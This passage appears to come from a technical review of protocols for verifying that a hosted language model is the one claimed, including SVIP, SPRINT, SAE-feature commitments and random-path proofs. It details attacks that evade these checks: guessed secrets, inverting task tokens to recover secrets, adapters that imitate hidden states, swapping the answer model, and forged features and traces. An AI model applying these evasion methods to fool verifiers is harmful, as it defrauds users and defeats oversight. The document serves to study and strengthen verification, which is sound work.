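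### Random input beats a guessed secret

The SVIP experiments test guessing only indirectly, through one baseline that feeds random numbers into the feature extractor. This baseline doesn't search for a good vector, yet it passes 1.97% of the time for Llama-2-13B, almost four times the 0.53% that Sun, Li and colleagues give for guessing a secret.

| Specified model | Guessed secret | Random input, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Random input, ToxicChat | Random input, web_questions |
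|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.53% | 1.97% | 4.33% | 2.05% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-30B | 0.48% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Falcon-40B | 0.31% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.13% | 0.26% | 4.40% | 3.38% |

The guessing figures apply only to LMSYS-Chat-1M. Labels for the hostile prompts in ToxicChat may lie closer together, which would make a secret easier to guess.

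Two explanations fit the high rates for the Llama models. Random input may lead the head to a prediction somewhere in the middle of the labels, which is close to more of them than a typical label is. Or the feature extractor may be using the task token, which carries information about the secret. Repeating the baseline with the token for a different secret could separate the two. The position of the predictions would explain the high rates if the pass rate stayed near 1.97%, and the token would explain them if it dropped.

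Either way, 0.53% is not an upper limit on how often a provider can pass without running the model. For the other three specified models, random input passes less often than a guessed secret. That is weak evidence of safety, because random input may land far from every label, while a deliberately chosen prediction would not.

These rates are also too low to threaten a user who checks 30 requests and requires at least half to pass. A provider with an independent 4.4% chance of passing each check would reach 15 passes less than once in a billion attempts.

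### A verifier with secret pixels

*SPRINT*, by Yao and Juarez, describes another verifier that depends on a hidden target. It identifies which image generator produced a picture. Many earlier methods look for statistical traces with a detector that anyone can reproduce, so an attacker can follow its gradient. SPRINT keeps part of the detector's task secret, and attackers have responded by guessing the secret and optimising against their guesses.

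For each generator, the verifier uses a secret key to pick 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256-pixel picture. It then trains a network only on that generator's pictures to predict those 32 values from the whole picture. The network learns how the generator's pixels relate to one another, so its errors are smaller on that generator's pictures than on others. To attribute a picture, the verifier runs the network for every generator and chooses the generator whose network has the smallest error. An attacker that guesses the wrong key trains its own network to predict the wrong values.

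Yao and Juarez tested this on 12 generators of human faces, and SPRINT identified the right one for 99.17% of unaltered pictures. They then assumed an attacker that knows everything except the key. The attacker builds surrogates, or copies of the detector with guessed keys. It then alters a picture by following the surrogates' gradients for 50 steps, changing no colour value by more than 0.05. A removal attack succeeds if the verifier identifies any wrong generator, and a forgery attack succeeds only if it identifies the one the attacker chose. Removal succeeded on 0.54% of pictures and forgery on 0.10%.

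Gradient attacks achieved 100% removal and 99.28% forgery against a public detector that was almost as accurate, at 98.38%. Secrecy also protected SPRINT on a harder set of six versions of one generator, StyleGAN2, which differed only in their training data and how the developers had varied that data. On that set, SPRINT was 98.83% accurate, and the attacks achieved 0.83% removal and 0.22% forgery.

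The guessed-key attack was weak, however. On the 12 generators, slightly blurring the picture caused a wrong attribution 1.24% of the time, more than twice as often as 50 steps of optimisation. An attacker using an ordinary classifier, trained to recognise the generators with no knowledge of SPRINT, achieved 1.02% removal. Gradients from wrong keys evidently contain little useful information about the real detector. Yao and Juarez don't say how many guessed keys each attack combined. Searching for one alteration that works across many keys, the counterpart of the best guess in SVIP, would test the hidden target more severely.

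In a test where part of the secret leaked, the attacker received some of the 32 true pixel positions for each generator and guessed the rest.

| Positions revealed | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.92% | 0.14% |
| 8 | 1.20% | 0.18% |
| 16 | 16.42% | 3.18% |
| 24 | 28.62% | 5.50% |
| 32 | 68.90% | 36.88% |

Knowing a quarter of the 32 positions helped the attacker very little, but knowing half raised the removal rate thirtyfold. Even when the attacker knew all 32, forgery succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 99% against the public detector, probably because the attacker still had to use networks it had trained itself instead of the verifier's. An SVIP provider with a user account has the real head, so it would not have this limitation once it knew the label.

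In another experiment, Yao and Juarez hid part of a public rule. They took a detector that summarises a picture in 63 numbers, each measuring variation at a different spatial frequency, and let the attacker see only some of them. With 32 visible, the forgery success rate fell from 99.83% to 14.89%, but removal still succeeded 76.05% of the time. With four visible, removal success fell to 40.09%, and the detector's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.57% to 36.48%. Yao and Juarez conclude that a secret works better when it changes the prediction task than when it conceals part of a known one. The loss of accuracy makes the comparison hard to interpret, because concealing numbers from an attacker should not affect the detector's own answers. The experiment seems to have changed the detector as well.

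SPRINT's low attack rates may not carry over to returned vectors. Its attacker has to start from an existing picture and can change it only slightly, whereas an SVIP provider can send any list of numbers. The SPRINT attacker also never submits a picture to the real verifier to see the result, which rules out the query attacks that Yao used against verifiers with public scores. The tests used only pictures of faces. Yao and Juarez also ran a test closer to model substitution, in which the verifier knows only the StyleGAN2 version a provider claims to use. With thresholds that accepted 95% of genuine pictures, the verifier wrongly accepted an average of 2.2% of pictures from the other versions. The provider in that test swapped the generator but did not try to alter its pictures to fool the verifier.

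## Learning the secret or imitating the model

A provider can do more than guess a label, because it holds the task token $t(s)$, which the platform computed from the user's secret, and can run the specified model whenever it likes. Sun, Li and colleagues tested one attack based on each of these. In secret recovery, the provider learns to recover the secret from the token. In the imitation attack, it ignores the secret and trains a small network to turn the substitute's hidden states into vectors like an honest provider's.

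### From the token back to the secret

The platform keeps the embedding network private, so a provider can't try out secrets until one gives the right token. But the provider can collect examples by opening a user account and sending requests from it to its own machine. The platform gives the secret to the account and the token to the machine, so the provider gets another pair with every new secret.

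With $N$ pairs, the provider trains an inverse network $i_\rho$, with weights $\rho$, to turn tokens back into secrets:

$$\rho^*=\arg\min_\rho\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\|i_\rho(t(s_j))-s_j\big\|_2.$$

For Llama-3.1-70B, the network takes the 8,192 numbers of a token and outputs 48 numbers between 0 and 1, which the provider rounds to bits. When another user's token arrives, the provider runs it through the inverse network. If the resulting secret is right, the provider can compute the labels and go back to direct vector optimisation.

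Nothing in the platform's training makes the token hard to invert. The training objective rewards tokens that indicate the target label to the feature extractor, and has no penalty for tokens that reveal the secret. A one-layer embedding would offer almost no protection. If the token were $t(s)=As+b$ for a fixed table $A$ and vector $b$, then 49 pairs with suitably independent secrets would determine both $A$ and $b$, and the provider could solve for any later secret. The real embedding network has four layers, which make the relation nonlinear and greatly increase the number of pairs needed, but this protection is only a by-product of the design.

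### How many pairs the provider needs

Sun, Li and colleagues trained a three-layer inverse network for 100 passes over the pairs and tested it on 1,000 pairs it had not seen. They counted a success only if all 48 bits were right.

| Pairs collected | OPT-30B | Llama-3.1-70B | Falcon-40B | Llama-2-13B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50,000 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
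| 100,000 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 200,000 | 40.1% | 17.3% | 12.4% | 30.1% | 19.6% |
| 500,000 | 84.6% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 65.1% | 30.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 92.3% | 84.9% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 59.9% |

With 10,000 pairs or fewer, the attack recovered no secrets for any of the five models. With 200,000 it recovered between 12.4% and 40.1%, and with a million between 59.9% and 92.3%. A million pairs cover only about one in 280 million of the possible secrets, so the inverse network must have learned a general rule.

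The size of the specified model doesn't explain the differences. OPT-30B was the easiest target with 100,000 or more pairs, while the smaller GPT-NeoX-20B was among the hardest. The figure for Llama-3.1-70B barely moved between 200,000 and 500,000 pairs and then quadrupled. Such jumps suggest that the result depends on how well a particular training run went, so a more persistent attacker might need fewer pairs.

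Training on the smaller collections also involved fewer weight updates. With batches of 256 pairs, 100 passes take about 4,000 updates for 10,000 pairs and about 390,000 for a million. More passes might not have helped, since a network can memorise a small collection without learning the rule, but the zeros in the first row come from only one inverse network with one training recipe.

Requiring all 48 bits to be correct also hides partial success. Suppose the inverse network got each bit right 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its estimates would have only about seven wrong bits on average, but it would get all 48 right only 0.04% of the time, so a test on 1,000 tokens would most likely show no successes.

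Such a near miss could help the provider if the labelling network's output changes gradually as bits of the secret change, because a nearly correct secret may then give a label within the user's tolerance $\eta$ of the true one. The measured distinguishability of over 99% doesn't rule this out, because it comes from random pairs of secrets, which differ in 24 bits on average. Probably none of the roughly 300,000 pairs measured differed in seven bits or fewer. A platform could easily test whether labels change gradually by flipping a few bits of a secret and measuring how much the label changes.

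### Imitating an honest provider

The imitation attack goes after the returned vector directly. The provider already has the task token and the feature extractor, and lacks only the specified model's hidden states. It therefore trains an adapter $a_\lambda$, with weights $\lambda$, to make the substitute's hidden states serve in their place:

$$\lambda^*=\arg\min_\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\big\|g(t(s)\oplus h_{\text{spec}}(x))-g(t(s)\oplus a_\lambda(h_{\text{alt}}(x)))\big\|_2.$$

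Here $D'$ is a set of prompts on which the provider has run both models under one secret. The first term inside the bars is the honest vector and the second is the imitation. Afterwards the provider runs only the substitute and the adapter.

This attack trains towards the output of an honest run, which the provider can produce itself, so the formula contains no label. The adapter attack on the simple protocol instead trained towards the correct label, which a secret can hide. This attack also doesn't need the head, so a provider with no user account can use it.

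For each trial, Sun, Li and colleagues drew a random secret and a set of prompts that had not been used to train the protocol. They trained a three-layer adapter for five passes over those prompts, then ran it on the usual test prompts. An attack succeeded on a prompt if the user would have accepted the vector. They repeated this for 30 secrets, with three substitutes for each specified model, and averaged the success rates.

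For Llama-2-13B, the average success rate stayed below 50% with up to 400 training prompts for every substitute. For Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed below 50% with up to 800 prompts for the smaller substitutes and up to 600 for the larger ones. An earlier version of the experiment included OPT-30B, for which the rate also stayed below 50% with up to 400 prompts.

These rates are far above those in the accuracy tests, where substitutes passed at most 2.44% of checks for Llama-2-13B. The main difference is that a trained network converts the substitute's hidden states here, while the accuracy tests used a random matrix. A few hundred examples are evidently enough to learn a rough mapping from one model's hidden states to another's.

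The adapters also had very little training. With batches of 128 prompts, five passes over 400 prompts give at most 20 weight updates, whereas direct vector optimisation takes 100 steps to forge a single vector. An attacker with the same 400 prompts could make many more passes, and these might well help further because the networks included dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising. The 400-prompt result therefore seems to reflect the short training more than a limit on what an attacker can learn from 400 prompts.

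### Replacing the secret

The platform defends against both attacks by repeatedly changing what the provider has to learn. Once users have sent $M^*$ prompts under a secret, the platform activates the next one. Once it has used $N^*$ secrets, it retrains the feature extractor, head and embedding network with a different random seed and training recipe, so the collected pairs no longer describe the tokens in use. It also limits how often a new secret can start, to slow down anyone collecting pairs.

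Sun, Li and colleagues recommend an $M^*$ of 400 to 600, depending on the specified model, and an $N^*$ of 200,000. From these they calculate how many prompts the protocol can handle between trainings:

$$200{,}000\times400=80\text{ million}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 200{,}000\times600=120\text{ million}.$$

The multiplication is right, but the result is a maximum because it assumes that every secret serves its full quota of prompts. Each secret belongs to one user, and many users may send only a few prompts. If 200,000 users sent 20 prompts each, the platform would use up its secrets after four million prompts.

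Sun, Li and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to collect 200,000 pairs because each new secret takes several hundred prompts to reach. This is true for one account, which would take about two and a half years to send 80 million prompts at one per second. A thousand accounts would take about 22 hours, unless the limit on new secrets slowed them down. Every new account also starts with a secret before sending any prompts. Sun, Li and colleagues don't give a value for the limit on new secrets, which also conflicts with the prompt quota for heavy users, who could reach 400 prompts before they are allowed another secret. The platform would then have to make them wait or keep using the old secret.

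The SVIP paper is stricter about collusion elsewhere. It rejects sending each prompt to two providers and comparing the answers, partly because one owner may control several providers. The same owner could just as easily control several user accounts and pool their pairs.

If $N^*$ counts every secret issued for a model, as the description suggests, an attacker can't get more than 200,000 pairs by pooling, and would have to be nearly the only user to get that many. Even an attacker with every pair would have recovered at most 6.4% of secrets halfway through the period between trainings. If each account had a separate count, there would be no such limit on pooling.

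A lower $N^*$ would be safer and would add little computation. The tested attack never worked with 10,000 secrets. If the platform retrained after that many, at 400 prompts per secret, it would retrain every four million prompts. The slowest retraining takes 5,125 seconds, or about 0.0013 seconds of processor time per prompt, which is less than either the provider or the user already uses for each check. The platform would have to send out new networks more often, but there seems to be little reason to wait for 200,000 secrets.

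### Whose prompts the limit counts

The quota of 400 to 600 user prompts is meant to force a change of secret before a provider has enough examples to train an adapter, but the provider doesn't need the user's prompts for training. It has the token, the feature extractor and a model with public parameters, so it can produce honest vectors for its own prompts. In the experiment, the training prompts came from a dataset.

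Training an adapter probably costs less than honest service, so changing the secret may not make cheating unprofitable. Training needs hidden states only for prompts, so the provider doesn't have to generate any answers. For a prompt of 48 tokens and an answer of 200, the pass over the prompt takes about a fifth of the operations in a full request. Processing 600 prompts would therefore take about as many operations as serving 116 requests. The specified model's hidden states also don't depend on the secret, because the token joins them only after the model has run. The provider can therefore compute them once and reuse them each time the platform replaces the secret.

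The quota shortens the useful life of each adapter, so a provider would have to train another for each new token or find one that works across tokens. Sun, Li and colleagues tested each adapter only under the secret it was trained on. An adapter that learned to reproduce the specified model's hidden states well enough would work under any secret, so changing the secret would not protect against it. Their experiments don't show how closely an adapter can reproduce those states.

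### What a success rate of 50% allows

Both limits use the criterion of Sun, Li and colleagues, who treat the protocol as withstanding an attack while the success rate is below 50%. A user who checks many requests can still distinguish a provider that passes half its checks from an honest one, which passes about 96% of the time.

This reply works only with a stricter threshold than the one half used in the earlier examples. With 30 requests and a threshold of one half, a provider with an independent 50% chance of passing each check would be accepted 57% of the time. If the user required 24 passes out of 30, that would drop to 0.07%, and an honest Llama-2-13B provider would fail only about 0.03% of the time. But the stricter threshold would reject honest providers more often on unfamiliar prompts. An honest Falcon-40B provider answering web_questions, where it passes 84% of checks, would fall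 short of 24 passes about 19% of the time.

This calculation fits the imitation attack fairly well, as long as the adapter works about equally well under each secret. A provider that used the attack for every request would be caught, but one that mixed it with honest service could use the substitute for about a third of its requests and still pass 80% of its checks on average. If the substitute passed only 2% of the time, that share would fall to about a sixth.

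The calculation doesn't hold for secret recovery, because the results aren't independent. A provider that recovers a secret can forge vectors for every prompt until the secret changes, several hundred prompts later. A batch of 30 requests usually falls under a single secret, so it tends to pass or fail as a whole. At the 40.1% recovery rate for OPT-30B with 200,000 pairs, about 40% of such batches would pass, and raising the threshold from one half to 80% would make almost no difference.

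A user could respond by keeping a separate count for each secret. A provider that always cheated would soon encounter a secret it hadn't recovered, and its pass rate would collapse. The count would be less useful against a provider that could tell which secrets it had recovered and ran the specified model under the rest. The 50% criterion doesn't distinguish between an independent error rate of 40% and a 40% chance of losing all protection for several hundred prompts, although these are very different risks.

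Sun, Li and colleagues measured only whether the inverse network returned the right bits. They didn't use the recovered secrets to forge vectors, but there is little reason to doubt that this would work, since the provider would have the head and the exact label.

### What honest runs reveal

The design may also leak information in another way, because anyone who holds the head can estimate a prompt's label from an honest run on that prompt. Labels for later prompts stay hidden only if these estimates reveal too little about $s$ to predict them.

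The SVIP paper doesn't test this assumption, and distinguishability may work against it, because a label that depends more strongly on the secret is harder to guess but could reveal more about the secret once known. Cryptographers face the same problem with secret-key functions, which they design so that even many known outputs don't help anyone predict the next one. The labelling network was trained to spread its outputs apart, which is a different requirement. A platform would need to test the labelling network for this leak separately from the leak through the token, because retraining the embedding network wouldn't change the labelling network.

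### Relying on the platform

All of this protection depends on the platform guarding its secrets and retraining on time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* criticises SVIP for relying on an intermediary and on training for each model. It says SVIP constantly refreshes its secrets because a provider might pose as a user. The paper's protocol runs directly between the provider and the party checking the result.

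Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, pointing out that users must trust the platform for both the networks and the secrets. These are separate forms of trust, because a platform could train everything properly and later leak secrets to a favoured provider, or guard the secrets well but distribute a head that accepts too much. A user who holds only the head, the labelling network and a secret can't easily detect either failure.

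Sun, Li and colleagues reply that a lightweight third party is necessary because preparing the verifier would cost each user too much. They compare the platform to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites and to the services that manage keys for secure hardware. The cost is a good reason to share the training, but it isn't a reason for the same party to know every user's secret. A certificate authority can vouch for an impostor, but it normally doesn't see a website's private key, so it can't look the key up in its records. The SVIP platform generates the secrets itself, so it is more like a key management service.

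The platform has a reason to behave well, since users who lose trust will leave. That incentive is weaker where users can't detect the misconduct. It also depends on the platform having no stake in the providers it checks. The SVIP paper has two authors who work at Hyperbolic Labs and lists Hyperbolic among the commercial platforms in this market, so who would run the verifier is a practical question.

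Pal and colleagues show one way to reduce the trusted party's role. The user hides a few test tokens at random positions in the prompt and sends it through a privacy-preserving system, which lets the provider compute on the prompt without seeing it. The attention mask, a table of which tokens may influence which, keeps the test tokens and the real prompt from affecting each other. The provider returns the model's scores for the next token at every position. The user then compares the scores at the test positions with values computed in advance from the specified model.

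The secret in this scheme is the user's choice of test tokens and their positions. The user chooses again for each prompt, so no platform issues the secret and no token carries it to the provider in readable form. For a prompt of 100 tokens and three test tokens, a provider would guess the positions about once in 177,000 attempts. Pal and colleagues' scheme still needs a trusted party to compute the stored scores, but that party does so once, in public, and could attach a cryptographic proof that the scores are correct.

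The comparison is also much stricter than SVIP's. Scores from repeated honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total across the three test tokens. The smallest difference was 471 after a single step of fine-tuning on one text, and 3,499 for a copy stored in 8-bit numbers.

These advantages depend on private computation, which is slow. A variant of the scheme ran one pass through Llama-2-7B about 15 times as fast as the best cryptographic proof system, but cryptographic proofs take thousands of times as long as ordinary inference. The check also covers the test tokens better than it covers the prompt. A provider that processed a random half of all the tokens would include all three test tokens about one time in eight.

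## Tying the vector to the computation and the answer

The attacks in the earlier sections produce a passing vector without running the specified model. A provider can also compute the vector honestly but return an answer from a different model. This works against SVIP because its returned vector depends only on the prompt, and the user never compares it with the answer. A provider could run Llama-3.1-70B over the prompt, return the genuine vector, and generate the answer with Llama-2-7B. It would pass about 97% of checks, as an honest provider does, without needing to learn the secret.

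Sun, Li and colleagues touch on this in discussing future work. Their design uses the "prompt-side hidden representation", which they consider sufficient in their setting, but they add that representations covering both the prompt and the answer might make the protocol more secure against some attackers. They don't estimate what splitting the work in this way would cost a provider.

### What a genuine vector costs

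The provider still has to process every prompt with the specified model. For Llama-3.1-70B, a 48-token prompt takes the 6.7 trillion operations estimated earlier, and a 200-token answer takes another 28 trillion. Running Llama-2-7B on the prompt and generating the answer with it takes about 3.5 trillion in total. The dishonest provider therefore performs about 10.2 trillion operations instead of 34.7 trillion, or 29% of the honest work.

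The substitution can save even more time. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it writes an answer one token at a time, reading all its parameters from memory for each token. When a machine serves a single request, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. An honest provider running Llama-3.1-70B, which occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, reads the full model about 200 times per answer. The dishonest provider reads it once and then reads the 14-gigabyte substitute about 200 times, which is roughly a tenth of the memory traffic. Machines that handle many requests together share these reads, so the 29% figure is a better estimate for them.

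The provider needs enough memory to hold the specified model, which rules out someone who owns only a small graphics processor. But a provider with several machines could keep Llama-3.1-70B on one of them to make vectors and run Llama-2-7B on the rest.

Cheating would save even more computation on long prompts if the check covered only their beginning. A token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so under the 48-token limit of the SVIP experiments, a provider could run the specified model on only the first 48 tokens. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 200, that is about 2% of the computation an honest provider would do.

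Computing the vector from the answer as well would not fully solve the problem, because a model can compute hidden states for any text, including another model's output. After Llama-2-7B generated the answer, the provider could run Llama-3.1-70B over the prompt and answer in one parallel pass to get genuine hidden states for both. This takes about 10% more arithmetic than honest service, but only a tenth of the memory traffic. The user would also need evidence that the specified model would have generated that answer. The last layer's hidden states contain this evidence, since the model computes its next-token probabilities from them, but SVIP's label doesn't test it.

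### Committing before the challenge

A related weakness affects any check in which the user requests evidence after receiving the answer. The provider can serve ordinary requests from a substitute model and run the specified model only when a request for evidence arrives. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, proposes that the provider commit to its evidence before it knows which parts the user will inspect.

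The commitment uses a Merkle tree. The provider hashes each piece of evidence, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, called the root, remains. It sends the root with the answer. To open one piece later, it sends that piece and the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree, and the user recomputes the root. With 256 pieces, the provider sends eight neighbouring hashes, which total 256 bytes if the hash is SHA-256. To change a piece after sending the root, the provider would have to find a different input with the same hash, which is infeasible.

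In Liu's protocol, the evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that interpretability researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero. The one for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features and the one for Gemma-2-9B has 131,072. A request runs as follows:

1. The provider runs the model and takes the hidden state of each token at one published layer. It applies the autoencoder's encoder and keeps the 32 largest features with their values.
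2. It builds a Merkle tree over these lists and sends the root with the answer. Each entry in the tree also includes the token's position, the model's name, and hashes of the prompt and the answer.
3. The user picks token positions at random, and the provider opens them.
4. The user scores the opened features against a public library and rejects the provider if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

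The library consists of 96 short prompts, called probes, which test abilities such as arithmetic, recalling facts or working out which person a sentence refers to. For each probe $i$, Liu recorded the 32 strongest features in the specified model, the usual value $\mu_{ij}$ of each feature $j$, and its normal variation $\sigma_{ij}$ across hardware settings. If the user applies all 96 probes, the score of an opened position is

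$$S=\frac{1}{96\times 32}\sum_{i,j}\frac{|f_j-\mu_{ij}|}{\sigma_{ij}},$$

where $f_j$ is the value the provider committed to for feature $j$, or zero if the feature is missing from its list. A high score means that the features differ from those of the specified model.

Liu set the threshold for Qwen3-1.7B at 1.509, the highest score among 112 honest runs. If those runs were independent, up to 2.6% of future honest runs could exceed it, at 95% confidence. They were not fully independent, and a new set of random seeds raised the median honest score from 0.67 to 0.96. The threshold for both Gemma models was 1.09, based on 64 honest runs each.

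### The comparison with SVIP

Liu tested 11 substitutes, four in place of Qwen3-1.7B and seven in place of Gemma-2-2B. Most were other models with a linear map that converted their hidden states to the right width. Two had also received extra training to imitate the specified model. The new protocol detected all 11, while an SVIP-style baseline detected none. The lowest score was 2.78 times the threshold for Qwen3-1.7B and 97 times the threshold for Gemma-2-2B.

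These results are weak evidence about SVIP itself, because the baseline Liu built differs from the design in the SVIP paper. Liu describes SVIP as a secret linear projection of a hidden state, which the user requests after service. In the SVIP paper, the provider holds the feature extractor, a four-layer transformer, and returns the vector with every answer, so there is no separate request for evidence to recognise. The 11 misses occurred because the baseline assumed that the provider answered every such request with the specified model, which made its evidence genuine and its scores match the honest median.

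The attacker in the baseline test could also run the specified model to produce evidence, whereas the attacker in the test of the new protocol committed to the substitute's features. A provider could pass the new check too if it ran the specified model over the same text and committed to that model's features. Liu acknowledges this but argues that it saves almost nothing. On one RTX 3090 graphics processor, with 96-token answers, serving the substitute while committing to the specified model's features took 97% as long as honest service.

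That 3% saving could be much larger for the models SVIP is designed for. A provider could let Llama-2-7B write the answer and then run Llama-3.1-70B over it once, with the tenfold reduction in memory traffic estimated above. It could also stop the specified model early, because the committed features come from a middle layer. In Gemma-2-2B, that layer is 46% of the way through. If it were at the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-70B, the provider would need about 56% of the arithmetic of honest service, before counting any saving in memory traffic. Liu notes that the 97% figure comes from one serving set-up and leaves out parallel hardware.

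### Forging the features

A forger could also skip the specified model and invent the 32 features. The library, the threshold and the scoring rule are all public, much like the head and the label in the simple SVIP protocol. But here the forger does not need gradient descent, because they can calculate the best forgery exactly.

Each feature contributes to the score separately, so the forger can find each one's best value and calculate how much it would lower the score. Suppose a feature occurs in three probes with usual values of 4, 5 and 9 and a variation of 1 in each. Leaving it out adds 4 + 5 + 9 = 18 to the sum. Including it with the median value, 5, adds 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, a gain of 13. When the variations differ, the best value is a weighted median. The forger ranks all the features by their gain and commits to the top 32.

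This forgery scores 44.24 for Qwen3-1.7B, about 29 times the threshold of 1.509, and 221.6 for Gemma-2-2B, where the threshold is 1.09. No other choice of 32 features can score higher under this scoring rule.

The 96 probes have 3,072 places to fill, with 1,472 different features among them, but the forger can commit to only 32 features at each position. Some features occur in many probes, and the best 32 fill about 12% of the places. Each empty place adds $|\mu_{ij}|/\sigma_{ij}$ to the sum. These penalties average 57.38, which is what a forger who matched nothing would score, and the best possible forgery only reduces this to 44.24. By contrast, an attacker using direct vector optimisation against SVIP has perhaps 1,024 adjustable numbers and only 100 conditions to meet.

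The argument has a serious gap, because an honest provider also commits to only 32 features at each position. If 44.24 is the lowest score that any 32 features can reach, then an honest provider cannot score 1.509 under the same rule, and the trained substitute that scored 4.19 could not have done so either. Liu must have scored the honest runs and the trained substitutes in some other way, so the ratio of 29 compares scores that were calculated differently.

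Liu most likely ran each probe prompt through the model and compared the result with that probe's own 32 features. In that case, coverage would no longer limit a forger who knew which probe was being scored, because the forger could copy that probe's 32 published values and score exactly zero. To prevent this, the user would have to keep the probes secret or score each committed list against many probes at once, but scoring against many probes would also cause honest providers to fail. Liu proposes secret, changing probes as a future improvement.

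### Gradient attacks through the encoder

Liu also tested attackers that train a substitute to imitate the specified model's hidden states. The attacker uses LoRA, which adds small trainable tables to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, and trains them together with a linear map that widens Qwen's hidden states from 1,024 to 2,048 entries. With tables of rank (size) 64 and 1,500 training steps, the attacker scored 4.19, the lowest of any attacker. Doubling the rank and training for 3,000 steps gave 6.42.

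A stronger version includes the score itself in the loss, so the gradient passes back through the encoder to the substitute. This made the attack worse. The lowest score with this term was 7.40, and several runs ended near 57.38, the score for matching nothing. Liu attributes the failure to the encoder's ReLU. A feature that is switched off outputs zero and stays at zero under small changes to the hidden state, so its gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to switch the feature on.

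Three other runs trained only on the distance between hidden states, with the weight of the score term set to zero. They differed only in their random starting points and scored 4.99, 6.89 and 7.80. The best imitation attack beat all three with the same kind of loss and half as many steps. A more careful attacker might well score below 4.19.

Training for imitation also damaged the substitutes' text. The 4.19 attacker's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 1.55 times its original value, and the Gemma-2-2B attacker's rose to 436 times. This damage may deter providers less than these figures suggest, because the protocol doesn't check that the model that made the features also wrote the answer. A provider could use a copy of the substitute without the imitation training to write the answer.

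The experiments cover three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Liu does not test models of 70 billion parameters, and excludes attackers that retrain the whole substitute, use a rank above 128 or train for longer. The commitment adds 2.1% to the running time when the provider handles 32 requests together and 18.5% when it handles one.

### Checking the arithmetic along a random path

A commitment stops the provider from changing its evidence, but the user still has to check whether the evidence is true. Liu's protocol does this by comparing features with a library. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* instead describes a test of whether the committed numbers follow from one another.

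Each neuron in a network computes one number, its activation. For neuron $j$, this is a function $\phi$ of the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it:

$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big).$$

A trusted party first publishes a commitment to the specified model's weights. For each request, the provider commits to every activation in the computation, from the prompt to the output. The user then sends a random number that selects a path from a random output neuron back to the input, moving at each step to a random neuron among those feeding into the current one. For every neuron on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them, and the user checks that the neuron's activation follows from these inputs and weights.

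A small example shows how this catches a false output. The network has inputs 1 and 2, two middle neurons, and ReLU as $\phi$. The first middle neuron has weights 1 and 1, so its activation is 3. The second has weights 2 and −1, so its activation is 0. The output neuron has weights 1 and 2, so the true output is $3+2\times0=3$.

Suppose a forger wants the output to be 5. It can claim that the second middle neuron has an activation of 1, which satisfies the output equation because $3+2\times1=5$. But that neuron's own equation then fails, since the inputs 1 and 2 give it an activation of 0. The path goes through that neuron half the time, so the user catches the forgery half the time.

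The researchers first considered checking a single random neuron. They found that two models' activations often differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. A path includes one neuron from every layer and ends at the input, which the provider cannot change.

Many linked equations are harder for a forger to satisfy than one label. In the simple SVIP protocol, the forger needs a vector that gives the right label, and nothing connects that vector to the prompt. In the random-path test, the prompt fixes the first layer of activations, and the weights determine each later layer from the one before it, up to the output. Only the activations from an honest run of the model satisfy every equation. A forger with a different output has to break at least one equation, but can choose where the break occurs.

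The test also covers the output, which SVIP's vector does not. If the user checks that each word of the answer follows from the committed output scores, a provider that takes the words from a different model will violate at least one equation.

### Forging a trace by gradient descent

The paper tests several forgeries of the full list of activations, which it calls the trace. In the main attack, the forger knows the weights and an output, and uses gradient descent to find an input that produces that output. The researchers then measure how far the resulting activations are from the true ones.

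The first target was a tiny network that sorts irises into three species. It has four inputs, two inner layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and three outputs. The researchers attacked 125 inputs 50 times each, with 10,000 steps per attempt. The table below shows the share of attempts in which a layer's average difference from the true activations was below each limit.

| Limit | First inner layer | Second inner layer | Output layer |
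|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000067 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.0046 | 2.5% | 27.5% | 98.7% |
| 0.308 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The search nearly always came close to the right output, much as it found the right label for SVIP. It rarely recovered the activations that produced that output, because many different inputs lead to almost the same result. With a limit of 0.001, 78.6% of attempts passed at the output layer, but none passed at all three layers.

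The second target was Llama-2-7B-chat, in the resource-intensive search described earlier. The researchers made 30 attempts on each prompt and measured about 3.5 million paths through the forged traces. The average difference along a path was never below 0.373, and its mean was 0.410.

These figures give only indirect evidence about the random-path test, because they measure distance from the true activations, whereas the test checks whether the equations hold. If the forger runs the specified model on the input it has found, every equation holds after the first layer, however far the activations are from the true ones. The forgery fails only because it starts from the wrong input, which the user would notice at the end of the path.

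The attack was also weak by the paper's own measure. When run normally on the same input, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differed by a median of about 0.105 along a path. A provider that submitted the base model's unaltered activations would have come about four times closer to the true values than the attack did after thousands of steps of gradient descent.

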